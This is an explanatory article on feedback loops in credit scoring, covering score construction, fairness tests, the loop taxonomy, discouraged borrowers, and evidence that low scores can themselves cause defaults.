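# Feedback loops in credit scoring and similar decision systems

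## How is a credit score made and used?

A credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850 in the United States, that ranks a person by how likely they are to repay borrowed money. Lenders use it to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. They then report what happened on each loan, and those reports are used to calculate the person's next score. This makes credit scoring a feedback loop, a system whose outputs change the inputs to its later outputs. Predictive policing and the risk scores that some courts use in sentencing have a similar structure.

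American banks began scoring applicants during the Second World War, when they had lost many skilled credit officers to the war effort and the remaining staff needed simple instructions. *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) traces the statistical version to the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac, who in 1956 founded the company now called FICO. Scoring became standard only after Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. FICO launched its widely used score in 1989, and the three large credit bureaus introduced a competitor, VantageScore, in 2006.

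### The credit file

Suppose Denise, who is 22, applies for her first credit card. The card issuer asks a credit bureau for her credit file, the record of her loans, payments and credit applications. Three private companies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep most of these files, and lenders supply most of the contents. For each account, a lender reports the type, opening date, credit limit or loan amount, balance and payment history. The file also lists bankruptcies, debts sent to collection agencies, and inquiries, which are lenders' requests for the file in the last two years.

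Denise has never borrowed, so she has no credit score. A FICO Score requires at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on within the past six months. A card issuer approves her anyway, with a $500 limit. She charges about $300 a month and pays the bill in full, but the issuer reports her balance on the statement date, before she pays, so her file shows her using 60% of her available credit. Her friend Paula spends and pays the same amount on a card with a $3,000 limit, and her file shows 10%. This ratio, called credit utilization, matters a good deal to the score. FICO (2026) writes in its consumer guide that "lenders determine how much credit they are willing to provide," while the borrower controls how much of it she uses. Denise and Paula use the same amount, so their ratios differ only because their limits do.

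Lenders also contribute to the other entries in a credit file. FICO groups the file's contents into five categories and gives each an approximate weight, though the importance of any one item depends on the rest of the file.

| Category and approximate weight | What Denise contributes | What earlier lenders contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history, 35% | Paying on time or late | The size of the payment due; whether she has an account to pay on at all |
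| Amounts owed, 30% | Her balances | Her credit limits |
| Length of history, 15% | When she first applies; whether she keeps accounts open | When a lender first approves her |
| Credit mix, 10% | The kinds of loan she seeks | The kinds of loan they grant |
| New credit, 10% | Her applications | Refusals that send her to apply elsewhere |

A credit file doesn't record refusals. When another card issuer turns Denise down at 24, her file shows only the inquiry, and applying to a third issuer adds another. FICO counts several inquiries for a mortgage, car loan or student loan as one if they fall within a short shopping period, but it counts card applications separately. The score also leaves out her income and the interest rates on her accounts, so an expensive loan can lower her score only indirectly, by increasing a balance or making a payment harder to meet.

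A credit file reflects the borrower's behavior as well as lenders' choices. Someone who repeatedly misses payments will have a poor file even if the loan is cheap and has a generous limit.

### From file to score

To build a score, analysts start with credit files from a past date and look at what the borrowers did next. According to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024), they usually check whether a person fell 90 days or more behind on any debt within the following two years. A person who did counts as having defaulted, even if no lender lost money. In the paper's data, which cover a million US households from 2004 to 2015, about 18% of people met this definition.

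Suppose the analysts have a large set of files as they stood in January 2024, and know which borrowers had defaulted by January 2026. They fit an equation, often a logistic regression, that gives each item in the file a weight. They choose the weights that make the predicted probabilities match the observed defaults as closely as possible, then apply those weights to Denise's file today. Her predicted probability is roughly the default rate among past borrowers whose files looked like hers.

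The last step turns the probability into a score. FICO and VantageScore keep their formulas private, but a common method adds a fixed number of points each time the odds of repayment double. With invented values of 600 points at odds of 2 to 1, and 40 points per doubling, the formula is:

score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds of repayment ÷ 2)

A 20% chance of default means the odds of repayment are 4 to 1, which gives a score of 640. A 3% chance of default means odds of 32 to 1 and a score of 760.

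Real credit scores only rank people by risk, and the default rate at a given score can shift with the economy. The widely used score that Albanesi and Vamossy tested ranked people reasonably well, with an average AUC of about 85%. This means that if one person who later defaulted and one who did not were picked at random, the score would rate the defaulter as riskier about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Default rates were 22% among "near prime" borrowers, 44% among "subprime" borrowers and 68% among "deep subprime" borrowers, so more than half of the people in the subprime band did not default. The economists' own machine-learning model reached an AUC of about 91% with the same kind of information, which suggests that some of the score's mistakes came from its formula rather than from gaps in the credit files.

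### Cutoffs and prices

At 30, Denise applies for a $300,000 mortgage on a $375,000 home. By now she has two credit cards, a car loan and a score of 665, which FICO labels "fair", five points below "good".

A lender can use a credit score to set a cutoff below which it refuses applicants, or to charge riskier applicants more for a loan, which is called risk-based pricing. Most lenders do both and choose their own thresholds. Mortgage lenders also have to meet the terms of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders and package them into securities.

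For loans that a human underwriter assesses, Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets a minimum score of 620 for a fixed-rate mortgage and 640 for an adjustable-rate one. Fannie Mae (2025) dropped the 620 minimum for new applications submitted to its underwriting software from November 16, 2025. The software analyzes the credit report directly, so the score is largely unnecessary. Denise could therefore qualify with a lower score than before, but her old credit limits and inquiries would still be in the data used for the decision.

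The score also still sets the price. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), dated September 9, lists an upfront fee of 1.875%, or $5,625, for a loan like Denise's (more than 15 years, 80% of the home's value) at a Classic FICO score of 665. At 780 or above, the fee is 0.375%, or $1,125. The lender pays the fee and ordinarily recovers it from the borrower, at closing or through a higher interest rate. A loan with no credit score carries a fee of 2.75%, the same as one in the lowest score band. Fannie Mae waives these fees for first-time buyers whose income is at or below the median for their area (120% of it in high-cost areas), but Denise earns too much to qualify.

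Denise's lender can now partly choose which score it uses. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relied on Classic FICO since the late 1990s, but in September 2026 they opened VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders. By the following month, it accounted for more than 20% of the mortgages going into securities, according to VantageScore's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since aligned their fees for both scores, so a borrower whose scores differ may pay less under one model than the other. A third model, FICO 10T, should enter a pilot in December 2027 and reach general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO retires, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026).

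Both newer models use rent payments when the file contains them, which adds a payment history that didn't need a lender's approval to begin. They also use "trended" data, which Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) describes as 24 months of behavior instead of a single snapshot. This could help Denise or make no difference, because using 60% of a $500 limit for two years looks much like using it for one month.

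### Four tests of fairness

Whether a score treats groups fairly depends on which definition of fairness is used, and researchers have proposed several precise definitions that conflict. A small invented example shows how. A lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups as high or low and approves everyone with a high score. The table includes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never sees.

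| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score: repay / default | 72 / 8 | 36 / 4 |
| Low score: repay / default | 10 / 10 | 30 / 30 |
| Default rate in the whole group | 18% | 34% |
| Default rate at a high score | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate at a low score | 50% | 50% |
| Approved, of all applicants | 80% | 40% |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 88% | 55% |
| Approved, of those who would default | 44% | 12% |

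*Calibration* means that people with the same score default at the same rate whatever their group. This lender's scores are calibrated because, in both groups, a high score means a 10% risk of default and a low score means a 50% risk.

*Demographic parity* means that every group is approved at the same rate. The lender fails, at 80% against 40%.

*Equal opportunity* means that applicants who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group. The lender also fails this test, because it rejects 12% of such applicants in group A and 45% in group B.

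*Error-rate balance* is stricter. It requires a scoring system to treat people with the same eventual outcome alike whatever their group, both those who would default and those who would repay. The last two rows of the table violate it.

The lender could reach equal opportunity by also approving 44 of the 60 low scorers in group B, half of whom would default. It would then approve 84% of group B and 80% of group A, so demographic parity would still fail, with group B now approved at the higher rate.

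Calibration and error-rate balance collide for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Treat each score as a predicted probability of default, and let *p* be the share of a group that defaults. Calibration implies that the average prediction across the group equals *p*. Let *D* be the average prediction for the people who go on to default and *R* the average for those who repay. Then:

*p* = *pD* + (1 − *p*)*R*, and so *p* / (1 − *p*) = *R* / (1 − *D*)

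Error-rate balance requires *D* and *R* to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same in both, so *p* must be too. If the groups default at different rates, no score can satisfy both conditions unless it predicts perfectly (*R* = 0 and *D* = 1, which makes the fraction undefined).

FICO denies that its scores are unfair to minorities, on the grounds that they leave out race and measure repayment risk accurately. Leaving out race doesn't determine whether a score passes any of the four tests, since the lender in the table could have produced its scores without knowing anyone's group. Accuracy is more relevant, but Albanesi and Vamossy found that the score they tested performed worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers than for others.

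### Loops that widen gaps and loops that close them

The four tests treat the default rates of 18% and 34% as fixed facts about the two groups. Lending decisions may have helped to produce them. Rona-Tas expresses the idea in a pair of equations, which in simplified form are:

rating today = *f*(file today) + error

file today = *g*(earlier rating, everything else)

The second line makes the system a loop. If a bureau computed everyone's score but nobody used them, credit files would develop just as they would without scores, and the system would have no feedback.

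A reinforcing loop enlarges an initial difference. Denise's 60% utilization lowers her score, so her card issuer declines to raise her limit. Paula's issuer doubles her limit to $6,000. Neither changes her spending, but Paula's utilization falls from 10% to 5% while Denise's stays at 60%. Rona-Tas calls this positive feedback and describes how bad ratings bring worse terms, which make repayment harder, while good ratings bring better terms, which make it easier.

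A balancing loop shrinks the difference. Paula may borrow heavily against her new limit and fall behind on payments, which is one of the ways Rona-Tas thinks an upward spiral can end. Denise, alarmed by a refusal, may pay off her car loan early and take on no new debt. Both kinds of loop can affect the same person at once, and it is hard to tell which is stronger by watching a score over time. A score that stays low for ten years does not prove feedback, because an unsteady income could keep it low even if lenders' decisions had no effect. There is feedback if Denise's later file would have looked different had her earlier score been higher and nothing else about her changed.

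## By what routes does a lending decision return as an input?

A lender's decision about Denise can affect her credit file, whether she applies again, how much money she has left each month, and which borrowers' records analysts use to build the next version of the score. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects by the part of the decision system they change and names a feedback loop for each part.

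Lending has five such parts: who applies, the applicant's real ability to repay, the features in her credit file (items such as utilization), whether she repays, and the data used to build the next model. Nobody can observe her ability to repay directly, so the features serve as a proxy for it.

### The five loops

In a *sampling loop*, the decision changes who applies next. A refused applicant may stay away from lenders for years. If lenders refuse one group more often, that group may make up a smaller share of later applicants and of the data lenders collect. The result is representation bias, meaning the data no longer resemble the population the lender serves.

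In an *individual loop*, the decision changes the person's real ability to repay. For example, someone may be able to take a better-paid job across town only if they get a car loan. The next lender then sees an accurate record of a person whom the earlier decision made richer or poorer. Pagan and colleagues connect this loop with historical bias, in which the data accurately describe an inequality that past unfair treatment helped create.

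In a *feature loop*, the lending decision changes what a person's credit file contains, whether or not the person has changed. Suppose two equally reliable people apply for the same card and only one gets it. A year of payments raises the cardholder's score, while the other applicant still has a thin file, one with too little history to support a precise score. The rejected applicant's file is now a worse measure of reliability than the cardholder's, which is measurement bias.

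In an *outcome loop*, the decision changes whether the borrower repays the loan. A high interest rate means larger payments, which may cause a default that a cheaper loan would have avoided. There is a loop only if someone uses the outcome again, for example to retrain the model. The default also introduces measurement bias, because it partly reflects the price of the loan but later lenders will read it as a fact about the borrower. An outcome loop can also prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give them extra care, which prevents some of the readmissions.

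In a *model loop*, the decision changes the data analysts use to retrain the model. A lender sees whether people repay only if it approved their loans (researchers call such outcomes selective labels), much as police record crime mainly where they patrol. The model loop, like the sampling loop, can produce representation bias.

Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 27 papers on feedback in decision systems and were able to classify every example. They also found that the distinction between individual and feature loops is often unclear in practice, because many researchers describe a change in people's qualifications when they mean only a change in the record.

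### Borrowers who stop applying

Some people want credit but don't apply because they expect a refusal. Economists call them "discouraged borrowers," and they are about as common as refused applicants. Ladeira (2023), in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, reports that across three surveys, 13 to 18% of US households were discouraged in 2019, while lenders rejected 11 to 23%.

Ladeira then examined answers from about 12,000 household heads in a New York Fed survey between 2014 and 2021. People who believed their credit score was below 620 were about 28 percentage points more likely to be discouraged than similar people who believed theirs was between 620 and 679. Women were about three points more likely to be discouraged than men, and Hispanic and non-white respondents were about two points more likely than other respondents. Both gaps disappeared once Ladeira accounted for the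 scores people thought they had.

Part of the 28-point difference probably reflects lasting differences between people. When Ladeira followed the same households over time, believing their score was above 720 reduced discouragement by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 14 to 28 points across different households. The smaller figures are better evidence of a loop because they measure how the same people's plans changed with their beliefs about their scores.

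Many discouraged borrowers may be wrong to expect a refusal. Ladeira fitted a model of credit card approvals to people who had applied, used it on people who hadn't, and estimated that 44% of the discouraged would have been approved. The survey didn't include credit scores, so the model used substitutes such as age and recent missed payments. People who stay away may also know of problems that the survey missed. An earlier study by Jappelli, using data from 1983, found that lenders would have refused most discouraged borrowers. Still, Ladeira plausibly explains the mistakes by noting that discouraged borrowers were more likely to have gone over two years without checking their score or report. Someone like Denise might avoid lenders at 27 because of a refusal at 24, and her credit history would stay short in the meantime, making a later approval harder.

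The New York Fed's figure for the discouraged share is lower than Ladeira's. It reached 8.5% in February 2025, the highest since the series began in 2013 (Fortune, 2025), and was still 8% that October (EMARKETER, *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward*, 2025). By June 2026, the rejection rate had fallen to 16.1%, from 23.1% a year earlier, and the application rate was the highest since October 2021 (New York Fed, *SCE Credit Access Survey*, 2026). Discouraged borrowers may be applying again because refusals are rarer, but a greater need for credit could also explain the higher application rate.

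In its most extreme form, a sampling loop drives a whole group out of the applicant pool. American lending shows no obvious sign of this by race. According to the Federal Reserve's *Credit* (2026), 54% of Black applicants in 2025 were denied or offered less than they requested, more than twice the rate for White applicants, and the gap has largely persisted for over a decade. Black adults still applied at a similar rate to White adults. Some could nevertheless have been discouraged from applying if Black adults needed credit more often.

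### A loop that removed an error

Pagan and colleagues illustrated the five loops with a simulated online platform, adding one loop in each run. The platform has 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, and it recommends one video whenever the predicted chance of a click is above 50%. In most runs, average interest in the video, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

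| Loop | Rule in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who get no recommendation leave; newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size | Group 2 falls from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | A recommendation raises a user's interest, and its absence lowers it | The two groups' interests move further apart |
| Feature | New, accurate information updates each user's record | Group 2's record, which began 0.2 too low on average, becomes accurate |
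| Outcome | A recommendation makes a click 20% more likely, and its absence makes one 20% less likely | Predictions settle about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |
| Model | Only users who get a recommendation add to the training data | Predictions soon become accurate for group 1, but take much longer for group 2 |

The researchers chose the rules and starting values, so the results show what each loop can do but not how often it does so in real systems.

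In the feature run, both groups were equally interested in the video, but the platform's initial records understated group 2's interest. New information gradually outweighed the old error. This balancing loop helped, because without it the platform would have kept underestimating group 2.

A credit file can correct itself in the same way. Suppose a recent immigrant has always paid her debts abroad, but American lenders can't see that, so her first score is too low. A card issuer approves her anyway, and each payment she makes brings the score closer to her real reliability. If the bureau removed this feedback by ignoring payments on any account that an earlier score helped her open, her score would stay too low.

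The correction depends on Denise getting a card and on the new entries being more accurate than the old ones. She has a card, but its low limit keeps her reported utilization at 60%, so each new entry repeats the same distortion.

The sampling run had a less intuitive result. The groups began at almost the same size, so the loop had no initial imbalance in numbers to enlarge. The imbalance came from their different levels of interest. Pagan and colleagues therefore think it is more useful to ask where a system eventually settles, and whether that outcome is desirable, than to label each loop as reinforcing or balancing.

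### Changing the behavior or only the record

Applicants who know what lenders look for can act on it. Pagan and colleagues call the resulting loops "adversarial", though they don't mean the applicant has bad intentions. Someone who pays off a debt to win approval improves their real ability to repay, which is a strategic version of the individual loop. Opening extra credit lines only to improve one's file changes the features but not the ability to repay. Applicants can also coordinate changes to their records to influence a model later trained on those records.

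Denise can change her record simply by paying $270 of her $300 bill shortly before the statement date. Her issuer will then report a balance of $30, and her utilization will fall from 60% to 6%, even though her income and spending stay the same. This arguably makes her file more accurate, since the 60% figure exaggerated the difference between her and Paula, though many researchers would call it gaming.

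How a lender should respond to applicants who raise their scores depends on whether the improvement is real. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that applicants will change their features whenever approval is worth at least as much as the change costs. As an invented example, suppose approval is worth $400 to every applicant, each extra point of credit score costs $10, and a cutoff of 620 would be best for the lender if nobody responded to it. If the lender uses that cutoff, everyone with a score from 580 to 619 will pay to reach 620.

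If those gains are purely cosmetic, the lender can raise its cutoff to 660. Applicants who started at 620 or above can afford to reach 660, while those who started lower can't, so the lender approves the same people it would have approved if nobody had gamed the score. But good applicants who started between 620 and 659 must each spend up to $400 to get a loan they already deserved.

If the gains are real, a cutoff of 660 may be too strict, because people who raise their scores also become more likely to repay. For a single score like this one, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the most accurate cutoff is between 620 and 660, inclusive. Their proof assumes that people who reach a given score repay at the same rate as people who had it all along. This is plausible for someone who has paid off a loan, but less so for someone who has only changed a payment date.

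Lenders often can't tell whether an applicant has improved their features or faked them. In one version of the problem in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the bank sees where each applicant ended up and whether they were qualified, but not what other changes they could have made. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) gives loan applicants three options: report their features truthfully at no cost, fake them at a low cost, or improve them at a high cost. If faking and improving both lead to approval, an applicant who cares only about getting the loan will fake because it costs less.

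### A refusal that seems to lower the score

When a card issuer refused Denise at 24, her score may have dipped. Her file recorded only the inquiry, which would have appeared even if the issuer had approved her. The decision didn't cause the inquiry, so this isn't a feature loop.

It did cause the second one, because Denise wouldn't have applied to a third issuer if she had already had the card. That inquiry is part of a feature loop, since it changed her file without changing her ability to repay. myFICO's *Does Checking Your Credit Score Lower it?* puts the effect on a score at less than five points for most people, although it can be larger for someone with a short history. FICO Scores disregard an inquiry after a year. On a scale where 40 points double the odds of repayment, five points change those odds by about 9%. The account that Denise didn't get could matter more, because it would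 have given her a longer payment record and more available credit.

FICO counts inquiries because, according to myFICO, people with six or more can be up to eight times as likely to declare bankruptcy as people with none. But that comparison mixes people who seek credit because they are in financial trouble with people who keep applying because lenders keep refusing them. If lenders more often refuse a group whose members repay reliably, and those members have to apply more often as a result, counting inquiries will overstate their risk.

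This case also does not fit the classification neatly, because Pagan and colleagues describe a single decision-maker whose decisions return to its own system. Here, one issuer's refusal changed the information that a different issuer used.

### A loan at a punitive rate

Suppose Marcus borrows $12,000 for a car over five years. Because his credit score is low, the lender charges 24% interest, and he pays $345 a month instead of the $249 he would have paid at 9%. Herrine argues in *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* that this kind of pricing can be harmful even when scores are accurate, because it gives the riskiest borrowers the riskiest loans. How often a higher price causes default is an empirical question, but suppose Marcus defaults and would have repaid at 9%.

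Pagan and colleagues use a loan like this as their example of an outcome loop, but it can also start the other four. The default goes into Marcus's credit file and lowers his score (feature loop). The lender repossesses the car, and he loses his job because he can't get to work without it (individual). Analysts include his default when they retrain the model, so people with similar files look riskier (model). Marcus expects to be refused, so he stops applying for credit (sampling).

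Marcus's file would contain the same default whether or not the loan had damaged his ability to repay. One way to tell which happened is to ask whether he would repay a cheap loan now as reliably as he would have before. If he would, the default makes him look less reliable than he is, and deleting it would make his file more accurate. If he wouldn't, perhaps because he still has no job, the file reflects his present risk accurately, even though the lender's price helped to create that risk. Deleting the default would then hide the risk from the next lender without making him any better able to repay.

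## Does a low score itself cause default?

A default like Marcus's is self-fulfilling, meaning it would not have happened if the borrower's score had been higher. Marcus is invented, so his case can't show whether real borrowers default for this reason. Recent evidence suggests some do, mainly people whose credit files already contain serious problems. For people with clean files, a slightly lower score seems to have no effect on whether they default.

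### Why correlation can't settle it

People with low scores default more often than people with high ones. This would be true whether scores only detected risk or also created some of it by leading lenders to charge low scorers more and refuse them more often.

Researchers usually deal with this kind of problem by comparing people who are alike in every other respect. With credit scores, the comparison fails for a mechanical reason. The score is a function of the credit file, so two people with identical files have identical scores. If their scores differ, their files must differ too, and the difference in the files (a missed payment, say) may be the real reason one of them defaults. In simplified form, researchers want to know *a* in this equation:

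chance of default = *a* × score + *b* × file + other influences

Holding the file fixed also fixes the score, so the data contain no information about *a*. Adding income or savings to the equation doesn't help, because the score still depends entirely on the file.

The sign of *a* isn't obvious either. A low score may make default more likely by raising a borrower's payments, or by leaving her with no credit card to use when her employer cuts her hours. But it may also prevent a default if it leads a lender to refuse her a loan she wouldn't have repaid.

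To estimate *a*, researchers need something that changes people's scores without changing their files or their circumstances.

### Two applications, 13 or 15 days apart

*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses the 14-day shopping period within which a scoring formula counts several inquiries as one. According to Inman's *Avoid credit dings when mortgage shopping* (2011), FICO designed such rules to protect people who approach several lenders to find the best deal.

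Suppose Ana and Ben each apply to two lenders for a car loan. Ana's applications are 13 days apart and Ben's are 15 days apart. Both files list two inquiries, but the formula counts one for Ana and two for Ben, so Ben gets a lower score.

Duarte and Fonseca used a method called regression discontinuity to compare people just inside the 14-day limit with people just outside it. People who apply twice in one afternoon may be quite different from people who apply twice over two months, because the second group probably includes more people whom the first lender refused. But such differences are unlikely to appear suddenly between day 13 and day 15, so if the default rate jumps there, the score is the most likely cause.

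An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average, for reasons unrelated to how people handled their money. The lower scores did not change the default rate among people with clean records, but raised it by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier derogatory marks (serious negative entries, such as a bankruptcy or a debt in collections).

The difference may arise partly because five points rarely matter to someone with an excellent score. Fannie Mae, for example, charges the same fee on a loan to anyone with a score of 780 or above. People with derogatory marks are more often close to a cutoff, and they probably have fewer lenders to choose from and less savings.

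Any harm from the extra inquiry may also be delayed. Inman described a second rule, under which the score ignored mortgage, car and student loan inquiries for their first 30 days. If that rule applied to the borrowers in the study, many would have taken out the loan they were shopping for before the extra inquiry counted. The harm would then have come mostly when they sought credit again, for example if they were refused a card or had to pay more to refinance.

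The main threat to this design is that some people know about the 14-day rule and hurry to meet it. They may also be more careful about paying bills, in which case the jump in defaults would partly reflect their carefulness. The result for people with clean records is somewhat reassuring, since careful people hurrying to meet the rule should have produced a gap there too. But it isn't conclusive, because people with clean records default less often, so a small gap among them would be hard to detect.

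### Is the effect too large?

An increase of 3.2 percentage points in the default rate is surprisingly large for a five-point drop in score. On the invented scale, where 40 points double the odds of repayment, the default rates of two groups of borrowers five points apart would differ by at most 2.2 percentage points, whatever the cause. If the estimate were correct, the effect of the score itself would be larger than the entire difference between the groups.

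The estimate may be noisy, or scores may have dropped by more than five points for people with derogatory marks, since five is the average for everyone. The harm could also be concentrated among people whose scores fell below a lender's cutoff. If lenders' cutoffs were 40 points apart, a five-point drop would push one person in eight below one of them. Those people's default risk would have to rise by about 26 percentage points to produce an average increase of 3.2. A refusal or a much more expensive loan might do that to someone already in difficulty, but it would be a very large effect for one inquiry.

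Duarte and Fonseca's more cautious figure is that, for people with earlier derogatory marks, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. Suppose that people in this group with a score of 600 default 20 percentage points more often than those with a score of 680. Then at least 2.6 of the 20 points exist because lenders use the scores, and at most 17.4 would remain if lenders ignored them. The 13% is a share of the difference in default rates between lower and higher scores, not a share of all defaults.

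A second study, by Purnanandam and Wirth, found a similar effect in an online lending marketplace. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* reproduces their abstract. A regulatory change in March 2020 gave borrowers of similar risk different credit scores. A FICO Score one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate over the following year by 76%. If 10 of every 100 borrowers would otherwise have defaulted, a reduction of that size would leave two or three defaults.

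That number probably doesn't apply in ordinary times. Many households lost income in the pandemic year while others received relief payments, so access to credit may have mattered more than usual. A standard deviation is also a much bigger change than five points. Still, the two studies use unrelated sources of variation, and both find that a higher score can prevent defaults. Purnanandam and Wirth add that errors in credit bureau data must therefore be costly for consumers. An error, much like Ben's two extra days, changes a person's score without making them any riskier.

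### When a better score leads to more debt

A higher score can also cause defaults. Chava and Paradkar studied people who borrowed from online marketplace lenders. The loans raised the borrowers' credit scores, which banks took as evidence that they were safer, so the banks lent them more. The borrowers' total debt grew, and credit card defaults then rose sharply, especially among subprime borrowers, leaving some people worse off.

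*Sequential Banking*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, treats this as a general hazard of markets where people can borrow from one lender after another. It uses a bank's approval rule to examine how a new loan affects default on a person's existing loans. The new lender has little reason to care about that effect, because the losses fall on the earlier lenders.

Even a small loan can have this effect. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues tested a credit-builder loan, which people take out mainly to improve their credit record. The lender typically keeps the money in a locked account until the borrower has made all the payments, so the loan works like a savings plan whose payments are reported to the credit bureaus. The researchers randomly encouraged some people to take one. On average, it did not improve their scores. People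 without existing loans fared better, but those who already had loans fared worse. Some of them fell behind on their existing loans, apparently because even a modest extra monthly payment was too much.

In Paraguay, Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) compared applicants just above and just below a bank's automated approval threshold. Other lenders looked up the approved applicants much more often, even long afterwards. The approved applicants also ended up with lower credit scores, though the evidence that they had more unpaid debt was limited. Some of them reported significant economic benefits, so a lower score doesn't always mean the loan was a mistake.

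A low score therefore has at least two opposing effects on default. It makes the loans people get more expensive, and it keeps them from getting some loans that would have overstretched them. Duarte and Fonseca measured the net result for people with derogatory marks who were shopping for credit, and found that the harmful effects outweighed the protective ones.

### What scorers gain from the defaults they cause

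A company that sells credit scores wants to show that they work, so whether it has a reason to avoid self-fulfilling defaults depends on how its customers judge the scores.

Imagine 200 borrowers who each have a 10% risk of default. A scorer correctly gives them all the same score, and 20 of them default. Suppose instead that the scorer gives 100 of them a low score for no good reason. Lenders charge these borrowers more, and their default rate rises to 20%. The other 100 still default at 10%.

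| | Same score for everyone | Half arbitrarily scored low |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among 200 borrowers | 20 | 30 |
| Forecast risk of default | 10% for all | 20% for half, 10% for half |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.125 |

When everyone has the same score, the score gives only a 50% chance of picking the defaulter out of a pair of one defaulter and one repayer, so the AUC is 0.50. After the change, there are 30 defaulters (20 with low scores and 10 with high ones) and 170 repayers (80 low and 90 high). In a random pair, the defaulter has the lower score 35% of the time, the repayer has the lower score 16% of the time, and the two tie 49% of the time. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of 0.60.

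The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. If the forecast *p* matches the actual default rate, the average works out to:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

At a 10% risk this is 0.09, and at 20% it is 0.16. With half the borrowers at each level, the average is 0.125. The forecasts are as well calibrated as before, but the outcomes have become harder to predict, because a 20% risk leaves more uncertainty about each person than a 10% risk does.

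So the same ten extra defaults improve one measure and worsen the other. Duarte and Fonseca conclude more generally that a scorer who aims for accurate forecasts would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one who aims to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not, because the defaults the score causes count as successes.

Some of the ranking power that Albanesi and Vamossy measured in a real score could therefore come from defaults that low scores helped cause. Nobody can tell how much from the AUC alone. Checking the forecasts against outcomes doesn't help either. In the example, the low scores were wrong when the scorer assigned them, but an analyst who checked later would find that exactly 20% of the low scorers had defaulted.

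One possible remedy is to judge scorers by forecast accuracy instead, but the Brier score can improve when more borrowers default. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the default rate *p* is 50% and falls as *p* rises above that. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, 68% of deep subprime borrowers defaulted. If worse terms raised that rate to 80%, the group's Brier score would improve from about 0.22 to 0.16, because default would be easier to predict.

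### Scores as a reason to repay

If scores had no consequences, there would be no self-fulfilling defaults, but borrowers would also have less reason to repay. *A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score*, by Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues, models this incentive. People in the model differ in patience, which lenders can't observe, so lenders update their beliefs about who is patient by watching who repays.

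In a hypothetical example, half of all borrowers are patient and repay 95% of the time, while the other half are impatient and repay 70% of the time. A lender who knows nothing about a borrower expects a 17.5% risk of default. If the borrower repays her first loan, the probability that she is patient rises from 50% to 58%, and her expected risk on the next loan falls to about 16%. If she defaults, that probability falls to 14%, and her expected risk rises to about 26%. The lender will then charge her more or refuse her, so even an impatient borrower has something to lose by defaulting.

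Chatterjee and colleagues show that this concern for reputation can keep borrowers repaying even when the only direct financial penalty for default is the administrative cost of filing for bankruptcy. They also show that a credit score can serve the same purpose as the lenders' beliefs.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, tested the incentive with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to 58,000 former clients. They randomly varied the advertised interest rate, the rate people received after accepting, and whether repaying on time would earn a good rate on future loans. Borrowers learned the second and third terms only after they had agreed to borrow, so those terms couldn't affect who took the loan. The promise of cheaper credit in future made people more likely to repay. The evidence that a higher rate on the current loan caused default was weaker, so it is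 unclear how often cases like Marcus's happen.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers in the United States. Borrowers who received messages saying that their FICO Score was available to view made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. The messages didn't change the consequences of a low score, so the result is only indirect evidence about the incentive. But it suggests that people act differently when they have their score in mind.

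The incentive works before a score falls, because the prospect of a lower score discourages people from defaulting. The self-fulfilling default happens once people already have a lower score and it makes their lives harder. Duarte and Fonseca estimated only the second effect, so their results can't show how many people would default if lenders stopped using scores. But the incentive requires only that scores respond to repayment. Taking points from Ben for applying on the wrong day gives nobody a reason to pay a bill on time.

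### How much of the inequality in scores does this explain?

Even if low scores cause some defaults, the large score gaps between groups may have other causes. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average VantageScore was 719 for White Americans, 670 for Hispanic Americans and 621 for Black Americans. People whose parents were in the top fifth by income averaged 740, compared with 630 for those whose parents were in the bottom fifth.

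These gaps appear early. The difference in credit scores between Black and White Americans is already 95 points at age 25, and it is 92 points at age 60.

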